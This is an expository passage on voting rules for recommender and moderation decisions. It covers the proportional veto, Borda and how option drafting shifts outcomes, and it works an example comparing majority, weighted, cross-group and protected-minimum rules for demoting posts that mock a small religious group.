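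In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) prefer the proportional veto, which gives a guarantee to groups of any size, whether or not anyone has listed them in advance. For example, if 30% of voters all prefer more than 70% of the options to a particular option, that option can't win. With ten options, a 30% group that agrees on the two worst can block both. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1981 that at least one option always remains.

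The Borda rule offers no such protection, because it picks the option with the best average rank no matter how many people get their worst outcome (*Computing the proportional veto core*, 2020). *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends the veto from a single winner to a whole ranking, which is what a recommender produces. The protection is strongest for first place and weakens down the list.

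Even under the proportional veto, the result depends on who drafts the options. In the earlier example, the two people who prefer Y are 40% of the voters, so they can block an option if they prefer more than 60% of the options to it. With only X and Y on the ballot, they prefer half the options to X and can't block it. If someone adds Z, they prefer two-thirds of the options to X and can block it. Y is then the only option that no group can block.

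A rule that ignored near-duplicates would stop Z from having this effect, but it could also leave a minority unprotected. Chooi and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, ignoring duplicates leaves two options, and a slight majority can choose the insult. The proportional veto counts the 99 neutral statements separately, which lets the minority block the insult. Chooi and colleagues therefore stress that the source of the options must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

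### Who loses under each rule

Suppose a platform proposes to demote posts that mock a small religious group. The group makes up 5% of users, and all of its members support the proposal. Another 50% of users belong to one political camp, where 60% support it, and the remaining 45% belong to a second camp, where 20% support it. Overall support is 5 + 30 + 9 = 44%.

| Rule | What the proposal needs | Result | Who loses |
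|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | More than half of all users | Fails, with 44% | The religious group, and any other permanent minority |
| Weighted groups | More than half of the weighted votes, with 30% for the religious group and 35% for each camp | Passes, with 58% | The two camps, whose members have less say per person |
| Cross-group agreement | A majority in both political camps | Fails, with 20% in the second camp | The religious group, and anyone whose proposal divides the camps |
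| Protected minimum | A majority of the religious group and at least 25% of all users | Passes, with 100% and 44% | The 56% of users who oppose it |

The opinions are the same in every row. Majority rule treats each person equally but ignores how much the decision affects them. Weighting can correct for this, but someone has to set the weights. If the religious group had 10% of the votes and each camp had 45%, support would fall to 46% and the proposal would fail. Requiring agreement across groups usually leaves the feed unchanged when the camps disagree, which favors people who already like it. A protected minimum can restrict what most people see to protect a few, and groups will compete to be recognized as needing protection.

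Different decisions therefore call for different rules. Majority rule seems reasonable for deciding, say, how many posts by one author a feed may show, because nobody is likely to lose every time. Weighted votes make sense when a decision affects some groups much more than others, and cross-group agreement suits factual corrections. Threats and abuse aimed at a small group call for a protected minimum, since the people most affected would usually lose an ordinary vote. A platform can also combine rules, such as by setting the minimum first and letting a majority decide the rest.

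Someone still has to choose the rule, and a vote on it would need its own counting rule. The best protection is probably to settle the rule before anyone knows which proposals it will decide, when people can't easily tell whether they will be in the majority. The operator could also publish the result under several rules, so that everyone can see when the choice of rule, rather than users' opinions, decided the outcome.
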